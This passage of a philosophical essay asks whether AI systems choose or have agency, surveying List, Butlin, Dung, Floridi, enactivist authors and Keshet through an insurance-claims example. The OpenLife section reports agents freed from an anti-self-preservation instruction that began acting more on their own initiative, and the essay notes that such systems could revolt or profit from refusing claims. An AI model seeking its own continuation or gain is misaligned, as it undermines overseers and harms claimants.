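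Shevlin prefers the third framework, partly because of a distinction between deep and shallow concepts. A deep concept requires a particular mechanism. Mental imagery and nausea are examples. Some people who report no mental images can still work out how an object would look if rotated, and we say that they do this without imagery, not that they have another kind of imagery. Belief and desire are shallower, since we ascribe them mainly from stable patterns of behaviour. This also lets him answer the worry about chess programs. Their "beliefs" concern only chess, whereas a language model has belief-like states about almost everything people write about, and can combine them. He suggests treating belief as varying by degree along several dimensions.

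Shevlin counts intentions among the states a minimal agent might have. If deciding requires no more than having such intentions does, an AI agent that meets List's conditions decides. Two further objections to List amount to the claim that choice requires more than this.

### Whether choice needs values or consciousness

The first comes from two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Their paper, *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that List has described only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal flexibly without a person's constant help. They say free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values. The insurer's agent may find ingenious ways to settle claims cheaply, but it cannot revise the goal of keeping costs down. They fear that if functional autonomy counts as free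 will, developers will blame their systems for harm.

List answers the fear about moral responsibility by holding that it requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. Critics also complain that the agent's goals came from its developers. He replies that if free will required control over everything that shaped one's goals, people would not have it either. The critics also accuse him of treating beliefs and goals as convenient summaries that cause nothing, but his third condition for free will requires them to make a difference to action.

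The point about revising goals is stronger. A handler can decide that her employer's targets are wrong and stop pursuing them, and none of List's conditions requires that ability. List could reply that it is a further capacity, which many animals that make choices also lack. The two sides would then agree about what the agent can do but not about whether to call it free will.

The second objection is that choosing requires consciousness. List replies that free will concerns what a system can do, which others can observe, while consciousness concerns what it is like to be the system. A being that behaved exactly like a person but experienced nothing could still meet all three conditions. This reply assumes that a system can have beliefs and desires without experience, which some philosophers deny.

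In *Choice Paralysis* (2023), a thesis about List's earlier work, Ryne MacBride argues against this view. To choose, an agent must compare its options with its beliefs and desires, and it can do so only if those states have definite contents. MacBride holds that they get definite contents from conscious experience. Without it, an agent would be stuck in "choice paralysis", because nothing would settle which option its desires favoured.

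This paralysis would not show in behaviour, since the insurer's agent would go on paying claims. Dennett could say that the best interpretation of the agent gives its states as much content as they need, though Engel's complaint suggests that this may not be much. But it is unclear whether experience does any better. A handler can believe that the owner foresaw the damage, or only that she could have foreseen it, and the outcome of the claim depends on which. MacBride needs these two thoughts to feel different to the handler, but many people who think one and then the other may not notice any difference in how they feel.

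## The view that agency comes in kinds and degrees

List's three conditions divide systems into those that choose and those that do not, and a strong chess program is an awkward borderline case. Other philosophers prefer to ask what kind of agency a system has, and how much. On this view, a bacterium, a cat and a claims handler can all act, but the handler can do things the cat cannot. AI systems may differ from one another in the same way.

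### Labels and rewards

Minimal agency, the lowest degree of agency, is whatever distinguishes the simplest things that act from things that do not act. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for it by comparing two ways of training a neural network.

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that learning must set up the connection between the thought and the behaviour. For example, a bird pecks at various things, finds that red pellets are good to eat, and comes to peck whenever its visual system is in the state that goes with red pellets. The state now causes pecking because it indicates red pellets. A thermostat also has an internal state that causes an output, but an engineer built that connection in, so by Dretske's standard the thermostat does not act.

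Butlin thinks this standard is too permissive. AlexNet, a network from 2012, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It outputs "panda" when its internal activity has the pattern associated with pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions as well as the bird does, yet it does not seem to be pursuing anything. The same is true of the insurer's network that learned from labelled claims.

During training, the label on each old claim gave that network the right answer, and its own answer had no effect on which claim came next. A reinforcement learner instead receives a reward after each action, a number that does not specify what the best action would have been. Its action also helps determine the situation it faces next. To do well over a whole run of actions, it must sometimes take an action that brings no immediate reward in order to reach a situation where more reward is available. Butlin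 calls this instrumental behaviour. On his account, an agent is a system that has learned to produce its outputs for the sake of what they lead to.

This account has some odd results. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best does not count as an agent, because pulling a lever does not change what the program faces next. A reinforcement learner still counts as an agent after engineers freeze its weights, because its training still explains what it does. But a network trained on labelled examples to copy the reinforcement learner's every move does not count as an agent, because its own training did not depend on what those moves led to.

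The case of the copy is the hardest of these to accept, because the desk's owner would get the same letter from either system. Butlin argues in defence that it is hard to distinguish AlexNet from a game-playing learner by looking only at what happens when they act, since neither does much reasoning before each output. That is a good reason to include history when explaining why a system does what it does, but it doesn't help someone who only wants to know what the system will do next.

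By the same reasoning, a language model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent, because during training its prediction of one word does not affect what it reads next. Butlin allowed that other training could change this. When developers use reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, the commands the model runs affect what it reads next, so a model trained this way probably meets his conditions.

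### A habit and a plan

Q-learning, the method behind a 2015 program that played Atari video games at a human level, shows how a system can learn without labels. The learner keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each situation *s*. The number estimates how much reward will follow in total. After every action, the learner corrects it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

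Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action available there. The discount γ sets how much weight later rewards get. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and α sets how much of that gap each update corrects.

Suppose the insurer trains a learner on simulated claims. For each claim, the learner can ask for a photograph or send an assessor, and neither step earns anything. It then settles the claim, which earns 10 with a photograph and 6 with an assessor's report, since assessors charge for travel. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and let every estimate start at 0.

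The first time the learner takes the photograph route, its estimate for settling rises from 0 to 5, while its estimate for asking stays at 0. The second time, the estimate for asking rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 5 − 0) = 2.5, although asking has never earned a reward itself. With enough practice on both routes, the estimates approach 10 for asking and 6 for sending an assessor, so the learner asks for photographs.

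Then fraudsters start faking photographs, and the insurer cuts the reward for settling on one to 0. The learner's estimates before each new claim are now:

| Claim after the change | Ask for a photograph | Settle on a photograph | Send an assessor | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6 | Photograph |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 6 | Photograph |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6 | Photograph |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 6 | Assessor |

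The system takes the worthless route three times before it changes. A planner would avoid this because it keeps separate records of what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth. Once its records show that a settlement based on a photograph is worth 0, the planner can work out that one route leads to 0 and the other to 6, so it sends an assessor to the next claim.

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, points out that psychologists use the same kind of test on animals, called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unappealing to it, away from the lever. If the rat starts pressing again straight away when it returns, it was acting from habit. The insurer could test the Q-learner this way by giving it claims that already had photographs, until it learned that settling them earned no reward. The Q-learner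 would still ask for a photograph on the next new claim, because its estimate of the value of asking changes only when it asks.

Butlin counts both the habit learner and the planner as agents, since the habit learner passes credit for rewards back along a sequence of actions and the planner looks forward along it. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is stricter, treating the ability to model the outcomes of one's actions as the essence of agency. The habit learner has no such model, so only the planner seems to qualify.

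In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that a system which, like the planner, searches ahead with a model of its environment may reasonably be said to act for reasons. On Dung's account of the argument, such a system represents facts that count in favour of an action, given its goals, and acts on them. The planner has a record that sending an assessor leads to a settlement worth 6. The habit learner's estimate is 6 because of a similar fact, but the learner stores only the number.

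Dung replies that this argument proves too much, because the brain also calculates outcomes when it guides a hand towards a cup. The person can neither reflect on nor experience these calculations, and we do not normally call them her reasons. He suggests that acting for reasons may also require beliefs, which the system can combine with one another and correct when new evidence arrives, and the ability to consider a reason *as* a reason and accept or reject it. A handler who hears about the faked photographs can ask whether they are any reason to distrust this owner, who has sent in a burnt desk and a crystal bowl, whereas the planner can only use the new figure.

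I think Butlin has found something that acting for reasons requires and that a habit lacks. Whether it is enough depends on how much of the handler's ability we count as part of acting for reasons.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players came to admire the move.

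AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search. One network had learned from records of human games to estimate how likely a strong player was to make each move. Another had learned from AlphaGo's games against itself to estimate who would win from a given position. The search explored promising moves and possible sequences of replies, returning most often to moves that turned out well. AlphaGo then played the move the search had explored most. According to DeepMind, the network trained on human games had estimated the chance of a person playing move 37 at about one in ten thousand.

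That network did not choose the move, since it rated it extremely unlikely. Nor did the network that evaluated positions, since it would have evaluated the positions after any other move too. The search compared the options, but without the networks it would have had little basis for comparing them. The final step only picked the largest number from a list.

List's test of what made the difference is a better way to find what chose the move. The search would have favoured another move if the positions that followed had looked worse, but the result would normally have been the same if a different processor had done some of the sums. The move depended on how the networks' estimates and the search worked together, so it makes most sense to say that AlphaGo as a whole chose it.

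AlphaGo's choice of move is at least a decision in the thin sense. It may be more than that on Butlin's account, because AlphaGo selected the move for what it led to and had learned from play how to evaluate the results. However, its programmers gave it the rules of Go, and Butlin denies that planning with a ready-made model is enough for agency, because it involves no learning. AlphaGo's learned evaluations probably supply the learning that Butlin requires. If so, the fact that the move led to winning positions can count as AlphaGo's reason in Butlin's sense. This fact does not count as a reason in Dung's sense, because AlphaGo could not consider whether winning was a good reason to make a move, or whether to play at all.

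Chai and Railton link AlphaZero's novel moves to its independence from human examples. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but move 37 shows that its search could override what it had learned from them.

### Dung's profile

Instead of a single line between agents and everything else, Dung proposes five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness. A system has a little if the intentional stance helps people predict what it does. It has a lot if, like the planner, it works out the value of actions from the value of their outcomes.
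- Autonomy. A system has a little if it can start behaving without someone setting it off, and more if it also relies on what it has learned rather than on what its designer built in.
- Direct impact, which Dung calls efficacy. This is the ability to change the world without a person in between.
- Long-term planning. The minimum is a learned sensitivity to what actions lead to, and the further ahead a system can plan, the higher it scores.
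- Acting for reasons, in the demanding sense that involves beliefs and reflection.

Dung himself says that ChatGPT without additions lacks autonomy and direct impact. The other entries below apply his criteria:

| | Thermostat | AlphaGo | Chatbot without tools | AI agent at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal at most | High, within Go | Minimal | At least minimal; tries another way when one fails |
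| Autonomy | Low; learns nothing | Moderate; learned its play, but only plays Go | None; waits for a prompt | Moderate; needs a task, then works alone |
| Direct impact | High but narrow; heats a room | Very low; a person placed its stones | None; produces text for people to use | Fairly high; sends letters and payments |
| Long-term planning | None | High in a game, none beyond it | Slight | Moderate; tasks of many steps |
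| Acting for reasons | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |

Dung says that one system has more agency than another overall only if it does at least as well on every dimension and better on some. By this rule, the AI agent has more agency than the chatbot, but the thermostat and AlphaGo can't be ranked, because the thermostat does better on direct impact and worse on planning.

However, Dung also holds that a system with no goals at all scores zero on every other dimension, so agency still depends partly on a yes-or-no question, whether the system has any goals. A robot that moved at random would have effects but would not be pursuing anything. If List is right that mentioning a desire adds nothing to our explanation of a thermostat, then the thermostat has no goals, every entry in its column becomes "none", and AlphaGo has more agency after all.

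Chai and Railton's own profile of agency has seven capacities, among them representation, expectation and learning. They see little reason not to call a robot vacuum cleaner an agent, or a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle. They want people to keep the limits of such agents in mind.

### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi thinks AI should teach us not to infer that a system is intelligent from a high score on most of Dung's dimensions. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he argues that AI has separated the ability to act from the need to understand, since language models act successfully and improve through learning without thinking, reasoning or understanding. People used to find this sort of agency only in animals and, they believed, in gods and spirits.

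One piece of Floridi's evidence was that ChatGPT, in January 2023, could not name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Later models solve such riddles. Floridi can say that a correct answer does not prove understanding, since his claim is about how the models work, but by the same reasoning the wrong answer was only weak evidence that ChatGPT lacked understanding.

In reply, van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, adopts Nyholm's view that people and machines act together. The person has to write a good prompt and know what to correct, so the pair has some intelligence. This describes a chatbot in 2023 fairly well, but it fits less well for an agent that handles a claim from letter to payment, though somebody still gave that agent the task.

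Van Lier also objects to the use of the word "agent". In earlier work, Floridi and J. W. Sanders defined an agent as a system that initiates a change in its environment, and they accepted that a person and an earthquake are alike in this respect. If an earthquake is an agent, calling ChatGPT one tells us very little. Floridi's 2023 article avoids the problem by requiring that an agent be able to learn, which a sea wave cannot do. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that Floridi and Sanders's fuller criteria (interactivity, autonomy and adaptivity) are still too broad, because an octopus's tentacles meet them but are not agents.

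One can hold Floridi's view and still deny that AI systems decide in the full sense. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a notice for one of his lectures, lists intention among the things AI systems lack when they act. On this view, the insurer's system pays for the desk effectively but without intending to.

### A threshold for agency

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) argues that describing agency in degrees is not enough, because people treat agents differently from things that merely resemble them. For example, someone whose cat has started pushing things off tables stops leaving mugs there, because they know the cat's tendencies even though they can't be sure what it will do.

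One proposed threshold for agency is that a system's actions depend on its history, the actions available to it and its environment, and change all three. An agent also forms new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to get food by cracking things open with a stone may start trying to crack every object it finds.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil applied this to two systems from 2023. In a simulated town called Smallville, language models controlled characters whose memories grew with everything they did. One character, whom the researchers had told to organise a Valentine's party, invited nine others. Three of them invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Inside the simulation, these characters met the threshold. Coscientist ran experiments in a real chemistry laboratory, but it had a fixed set of four tools and kept no memory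 between tasks. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that language models were not yet agents, but that a system combining the two designs might be.

The insurer's system would come close if it kept notes on past claims and wrote new tools for itself. It would also need a new goal, such as warning customers about crystal bowls. A new goal is harder to establish, because the warnings might be only a means of keeping costs down. Similarly, the monkey's cracking might be only a means of finding food.

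Agency can come in degrees and still have a threshold, as age does in law. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want the threshold to help people decide whether to trust a system or only rely on it as they would on a machine. But the cat is clearly an agent, and people do not trust it with the mugs. They would answer that such trust applies only to agents that are rational and moral, as people are. In that case, crossing the threshold does not settle whether the insurer should let its system pay claims unsupervised. Dung's separate ratings for planning and direct impact would be more useful, since they bear on how much damage the system could do.

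### Whose goal the reward is

Someone might object to Butlin, as critics did to List, that the learner's goals belong to its developers. They could say that an engineer at the insurer chose the rewards because she wants cheap settlements, and that the learner is only her means of getting them.

Butlin replies that a history of learning can give a system a goal, much as a history of natural selection gives a heart the function of pumping blood. The heart has no goal, but the learner does, because it produces whole sequences of actions and keeps the ones that have contributed to greater reward. This explanation holds regardless of who set the reward. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil agree with List that machines are not special in being given goals, since nature, metaphorically, gave living things their first ones. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, argues similarly that even if machines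 borrow their agency from the people they act for, they still act.

A sheepdog seems to support Butlin. The farmer wants the sheep in the pen and trains the dog with treats, but the dog does the herding. An objector can reply that the dog liked treats before it met the farmer, whereas the learner liked nothing before the engineer wrote the rule that adjusts its estimates. Butlin can answer that the dog's taste for treats also has an outside cause, since its ancestors did better if they liked food. I think this shows that a goal can be a system's own even if something else put it there. It does not show that the learner's reward matters to it as food matters to a dog, but Butlin's definition of a goal does not require that.

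### Whether a profile avoids the question

A critic of Dung may feel that the five ratings in the table answer a different question from hers, which was whether anyone decided to pay for the desk.

Dung can reply that his account still gives some plain answers, such as that a pocket calculator is not an agent, and that the ratings break her question into parts that researchers can investigate. They can test for goal-directed control with a devaluation experiment, and for planning by checking whether a system gives up small gains now for a larger one later. If she means deciding in the full sense, the relevant rating is in the last row of the table. A high score in another row cannot make up for a low one there. AlphaGo, for example, was skilled at planning but had no view on whether to play.

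This is a good reply, but whether these systems decide in the full sense still depends on the row where the entries for the chatbot and the AI agent are "disputed". Wong also separates whether a system is an agent from whether a particular piece of its behaviour is an action. A capable agent might pay for the desk because it weighed the evidence, or because a fault in the software sent the payment twice. Settling which it was requires the history of that payment, which no profile can cover.

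The critic may instead have meant "anyone" literally, and be asking whether there is a subject at all. Like List, Dung leaves consciousness out of his account, in his case because it is so hard to investigate, and he allows that an unconscious system might in principle score the maximum on all five dimensions. Someone who thinks that deciding requires a subject for whom something is at stake would conclude that what matters is missing from the profile. They might consider a bacterium, which has to keep itself alive, more of a decider than AlphaGo.

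## The view that only a living or committed being can decide

A bacterium dies if it finds no sugar, but AlphaGo would have worked just as well after losing to Lee Sedol. Some philosophers think this difference matters more to agency than skill at planning does, because they hold that only something that keeps itself in existence can act. A separate argument is that an agent must be able to commit itself to what it does and answer for it, which a bacterium cannot do either.

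### Norms that come from staying in being

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that language models are not autonomous agents. They accept that a model could easily count as one if agency meant drawing inferences from representations. Their own standard comes from the enactive approach, which explains minds by starting from how living things maintain themselves.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), compared definitions of agency from several fields and found that an agent is, at the least, a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They drew three conditions from this:

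- Individuality. The system marks itself off from its surroundings. What counts as part of a clock depends on people who want to tell the time, but a bacterium makes its own membrane.
- Interactional asymmetry. The system is an active source of its dealings with the environment.
- Normativity. It regulates those dealings by norms of its own.

The table gives their verdicts on four cases, and adds the verdict of Barandiaran and Almendros on language models:

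| | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | No | Partly | No | No |

The person with the tremor is an agent in other respects, but the tremor is not one of her actions.

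Normativity most needs explaining, because it is not obvious how a bacterium could have norms. A bacterium is a network of chemical reactions that produce its parts, including the membrane that holds the reactions together. Each reaction depends on others and would run down without them, so the bacterium lasts only as long as the network keeps running. Sugar is therefore good for it and poison bad for it, whether or not anyone is observing. The bacterium can fail to find sugar, in a way that a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues call this permanent exposure to failure precariousness.

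Smith said that nothing matters to a computer, but his readers could not tell what it would mean for something to matter. One answer, based on precariousness, is that something matters to a system if it helps or harms the activity by which the system keeps itself going.

A candle flame helps sustain itself, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it is not an agent, because it does not adjust when the wax runs low. An agent must also adjust how it interacts with its environment in ways that help sustain the agent.

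This adjustment is what the asymmetry condition requires, and it is hard to state exactly. A diver and a man who has slipped off the same cliff fall in much the same way, and gravity does most of the work in both cases. Barandiaran and colleagues write S for the state of the system, E for the state of the environment, and Q for the conditions under which they affect each other, such as whether there is rock underfoot. In slightly simplified notation:

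dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during a period T, where p is one of the conditions in Q

The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike, since each changes in a way that depends on both. In the third, the system's own state changes one of the conditions for a time, as when the diver's muscles, unlike the other man's, took him off the rock.

People often act against their bodily interests, as a claims handler does when she works through lunch to finish the file on the burnt desk. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that people maintain their habits as well as their bodies. A person's habits form a network that lasts only because she keeps acting on them, and this network gives her a second identity with its own norms. The handler checks the file properly because she has become a careful handler, and each file she checks helps to keep her that way.

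### Why a language model falls short

The insurer's model did not produce itself and does not repair itself, so it fails the individuality condition. It is also hard to say what the individual would be. The weights are a fixed set of operations, the text of each claim only passes through them, and the chips could equally run other software, such as a spreadsheet.

The model fails the normativity condition because the measure of error used in training comes from the engineers, and a bad answer does the model no harm. Barandiaran and Almendros see a sign of this in the fact that models can find their own mistakes when asked but otherwise do not notice them. This sign is now less reliable, because models trained to reason at length often correct themselves partway through. But the argument does not depend on it, because a system can find errors unasked without having anything to lose by missing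 them, as a spellchecker does.

Models do best on the asymmetry condition. A model needs a prompt to start, but it then reads its own output as it continues. With tools and a memory, it can shape much of what it reads later, as the insurer's agent does when it writes to the owner for a photograph. Barandiaran and Almendros count this as partly meeting the condition.

Barandiaran and Almendros classify language models as automata, which can work unsupervised but cannot set their own norms, rather than as agents. They distinguish an operation, which a mechanism carries out and somebody else defines, from an action, which the agent itself defines. They use "task" for either. The handler and the insurer's system perform the same task when they settle a claim, but only the handler acts. The system is an "interlocutor automaton", or a "library-that-talks". Its letters have the structure of purposeful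 writing because it learned from people who wrote with purposes, and further training keeps the letters within bounds that people can accept. Barandiaran and Almendros reverse Floridi's phrase "agency without intelligence" to "(collective) intelligence without agency", since the intelligence belongs to everyone who wrote the texts.

In *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026), Barandiaran and Almendros accept this conclusion about language models and note that, in enactive theory, people make sense of things together only if each of them is autonomous. Yet millions of people treat a chatbot as a conversation partner or coworker. Barandiaran and Almendros say that the person supplies the missing partner, as when someone imagines a conversation with an absent friend, except that the person using a chatbot receives real replies.

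They think the software can also become part of a person's intentions. If the handler types "We are sorry to" and the software suggests "tell you that we cannot pay", she may accept the suggestion and treat the sentence as her own before she has decided what to do. They call this mixture of outside prompting and inner intention "midtended" agency. On their account she is still the only agent, but it is harder to say where her decision began.

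### The argument from commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, starts from moral responsibility. His argument, slightly shortened, runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments.
2. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
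4. Systems built on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have neither such thoughts nor such ownership.
5. So these systems are not proper subjects of moral responsibility.

Two contrasts explain premise 2. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is faulty but not mistaken, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, and Keshet says that the woman's thought has intrinsic intentionality while the thermometer's reading has only derived intentionality. The second contrast concerns ownership. Someone who deceives a friend can defend the lie or disown it, whereas someone who knocks over a vase during an epileptic seizure has nothing to defend.

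The title refers to how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities, which is usually by a random draw. The probability of word *i* comes from the scores z that the network gives to the possible words:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T, the "temperature", is a setting that controls how far the draw favours high scores. Suppose the insurer's model has only "pay" and "refuse" left to consider, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 when T is 1. These are the expected results if it processes the same claim a thousand times:

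| Setting | Runs that end in "pay" |
|---|---|
| T = 2 | 604 |
| T = 1 | 700 |
| T = 0.5 | 845 |
| Always take the likeliest word | 1,000 |

The desk is the same in the runs that pay and the runs that refuse. Keshet is right to conclude that random variation does not amount to choice, but few people would say that it does. List's alternatives, for example, do not depend on randomness. An engineer can also remove the random draw, as the bottom row of the table shows, and Keshet does not think the system would then begin to choose. So premise 4 must rest on something other than sampling.

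Keshet supports this view partly by describing how models learn. He says that they learn to predict the next word of human text and that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of the first stage of training but not of all later stages. Barandiaran and Almendros describe stages in which a model writes its own chains of reasoning and training rewards the better ones. Such training does not show that a model owns its conclusions, but it means we can't deny this on the ground that the model never learned from its own output.

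Keshet also points out that a model may write that one ought to keep promises and later justify breaking one, without treating either statement as binding. People contradict themselves too, but the handler who has written two incompatible letters about the desk must withdraw one. A model given both letters will probably also apologise and withdraw one. Keshet would call this simulated commitment, but he proposes no test to distinguish it from real commitment.

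Keshet's replies to other philosophers have the same weakness. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role inside a system. Keshet answers that playing this role is not enough unless the states mean something to the system and the system owns its outputs, which repeats premise 2. To those who follow Dennett, he replies that treating a system as if it had beliefs helps people predict it but doesn't make the beliefs meaningful to the system. This describes the disagreement fairly, but Dennett thought there was no further fact about whether the beliefs are meaningful to the system.

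The conclusion is also narrower than the title. If the argument succeeds, it shows that the insurer's system does not make the kind of choice it could be blamed for, and responsibility stays with the people and institutions behind it. A four-year-old can choose between two biscuits without anyone holding her morally responsible as they would an adult, and the system might still choose in that way.

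*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) appeals to a standing that people confer through the practice of holding one another to what they say, and rejects the search for a capacity that a system has or lacks. When the system writes that the insurer will pay £1,200, the letter can count as a promise whatever went on inside the system. This explains why the owner can rely on the letter. It also suggests that the commitment is the insurer's, so it gives little support to the view that the system made the promise.

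### Purposes from designers and purposes from evolution

The thermometer's readings get their meaning from people. We can't conclude the same about an AI system just because people designed it, since evolution shaped us and our purposes are still supposed to be our own.

Dennett drew the opposite conclusion, that human purposes are derived too. His example was a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. If its owners move it to Panama, where a local coin sets off the same mechanism, accepting that coin may become the machine's function rather than an error, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thought that our thoughts likewise get their meaning from what natural selection built us to do. In *Postscript, 1994*, he was surprised that philosophers dismissed his suggestion that people are survival machines for their genes, since he considered the biology uncontroversial.

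*The Biological plausibility of Dennett's Account* objects that Dennett misunderstood how natural selection works. Unlike an engineer, selection has no intentions, so it has no purposes to pass on to us. But if such a process can produce a being with its own purposes, then a purpose need not come from an earlier purpose. Anyone who argues that a designed system cannot have its own purposes must still explain why being designed would prevent this. Keshet does not discuss evolution, so he leaves this question open.

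Barandiaran and colleagues have an answer, because they hold that a system's norms depend on how it is organised now, not on who or what produced it. If chemists assembled a cell from bottled ingredients, sugar would be good for it as soon as it began to maintain itself. Barandiaran and Almendros add that an autonomous agent can adopt norms from outside. The insurer gave the handler her rule about treating owners fairly, but it became hers once breaking it began to trouble her. Butlin located a learner's goals in its history of reward, but on this account no history is enough unless there is something the system must now keep going.

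### Brains and probabilities

A neuroscientist could describe the handler's brain as a network of cells, each firing with a probability that depends on what the others are doing. If a complete description like this ruled out choice, the handler would not choose either.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue, against people who dismiss language models as merely statistical, that a system's powers depend on how its basic processes are organised, not on whether those processes are random. In their view, language models are not agents because they lack the organisation that agency requires.

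Keshet relies on the claim that probabilities fully characterise what a model does, but he does not answer the comparison with brains. He could reply that the handler owns her decisions and the model does not. If she cannot make up her mind about the desk and tosses a coin, for instance, we can still ask her why she left it to a coin. But that reply depends entirely on ownership, and the probabilities are irrelevant to it.

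### An AI agent that pays its own way

One way to give a machine something to lose is to make it earn the money it needs to run. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OpenLife* with six AI agents, each built on a language model with long-term memory and internet access. Every call to the model cost money, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead. The researchers gave the agents no particular job.

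None of the agents earned enough to survive on before the starting balance of $600 ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June an agent named sami sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5, the first income any of them had earned unaided.

The agents did begin to act more on their own initiative. But Masumori and colleagues had removed the software's original instruction not to pursue self-preservation and had told the agents that they were artificial life. They admit that they cannot separate behavior that emerged on its own from behavior the new wording produced.

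Even an AI agent that paid all its bills would probably not meet the enactive conditions. An empty account stops the agent only because somebody wrote a rule that stops it, whereas a starving bacterium stops without one. The model's weights do not decay when the money runs out, and the agent's earnings do not rebuild them. The agent would not have to be alive to meet the conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also notes that the conditions do not mention being alive. The agent could also depend on servers it did not build, since a bacterium depends on sugar it did not make.

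Sami's memory is a more promising candidate than its bank balance. Each time the agent wakes, it reads files that describe who it is and how it should act, and it can rewrite them. This resembles the network of habits that Barandiaran and Almendros find in people. But unlike a habit, a file doesn't fade when it goes unused. Masumori and colleagues themselves do not claim that the system produces itself or that its processes fully sustain one another.

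*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) proposes precariousness as a condition that engineers could build into an artificial system. It defines a system as precarious if it regulates the conditions of its own continued working, those conditions can fail and depend partly on what the system does, and changes in them affect its later behaviour. A budget like sami's comes close to meeting this definition. Whether that is enough depends on whether a danger that engineers installed, and could remove with one line of code, is really a danger to the system. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility of a genuinely digital agent.

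They also warn that a system able to create its own norms could revolt against ours, and suggest that lacking this ability may be a safety feature. If the insurer made its agent pay for its servers out of what it saved on claims, the agent would have something closer to a stake in the burnt desk case, but it would benefit from refusing the claim.

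## Whether solving abstraction puzzles shows abstraction

A system with nothing at stake might still be able to abstract. The handler who came up with "damage by focused light" had to ignore that one claim was for a desk and another for a sofa, and notice how the heat had reached them. That step doesn't obviously require her to be alive or to care about the owners. Researchers can also test for abstraction by giving a system a few examples and checking what it does with a new one. AI systems now do extremely well on some such tests, but researchers disagree about whether the scores show abstraction, and philosophers disagreed about what abstraction is long before computers existed.

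### The general idea of a triangle

Every triangle anyone has seen had sides of particular lengths, yet people can think about triangles in general and prove things about all of them. In 1690 John Locke suggested that the mind forms a general idea by leaving out whatever differs between particular examples. He saw the odd result that the general triangle could be neither equilateral nor scalene (with three unequal sides), but had to be "all and none of these at once".

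George Berkeley replied that he could form no such idea. He could picture only particular triangles, and he thought one became general when a person used it to stand for the others. A geometer draws a single triangle, but the proof covers every triangle because the geometer never mentions the lengths of the sides. David Hume tried to explain how one triangle could stand for the rest. In his example, someone pictures an equilateral triangle and hears that the three angles of a triangle are always equal. The claim fits the picture, but other triangles soon come to mind and the person sees that it is false. For Hume, a general idea was a particular image together with a habit of calling up others when needed. He could not say how the habit worked, and called it "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

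The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2018 that deep networks show how abstraction can work without magic. His main example is the convolutional network, which recognises objects in images. Its first layer contains detectors for short edges at particular places and angles. The network then keeps the strongest response from each group of neighbouring detectors, so an edge still registers if it moves slightly. Later layers do the same with combinations of edges, such as corners, and then with combinations of corners. After many layers, the network responds in much the same way to a triangle of any size, in any position.

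Geometrically, each image is a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel. The triangles are at first scattered among the squares, but each layer of the network bends the space until a simple boundary separates the two. The region on the triangles' side covers every kind of triangle without being any one of them, as Locke wanted, and each point in it is a particular triangle, as Berkeley insisted. A network that runs the process in reverse can produce new examples on demand, which is roughly what Hume's habit was supposed to do.

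Buckner's account explains how a system could group triangles together without needing an impossible picture, but it does not guarantee that the system groups things by the feature people have in mind. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues replaced the fur in a photograph of a cat with the texture of elephant skin. A network trained on ordinary photographs classified the image as an elephant. The network had used a texture that pictures of elephants have in common, while a person would have used the shape.

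### Chollet's measure

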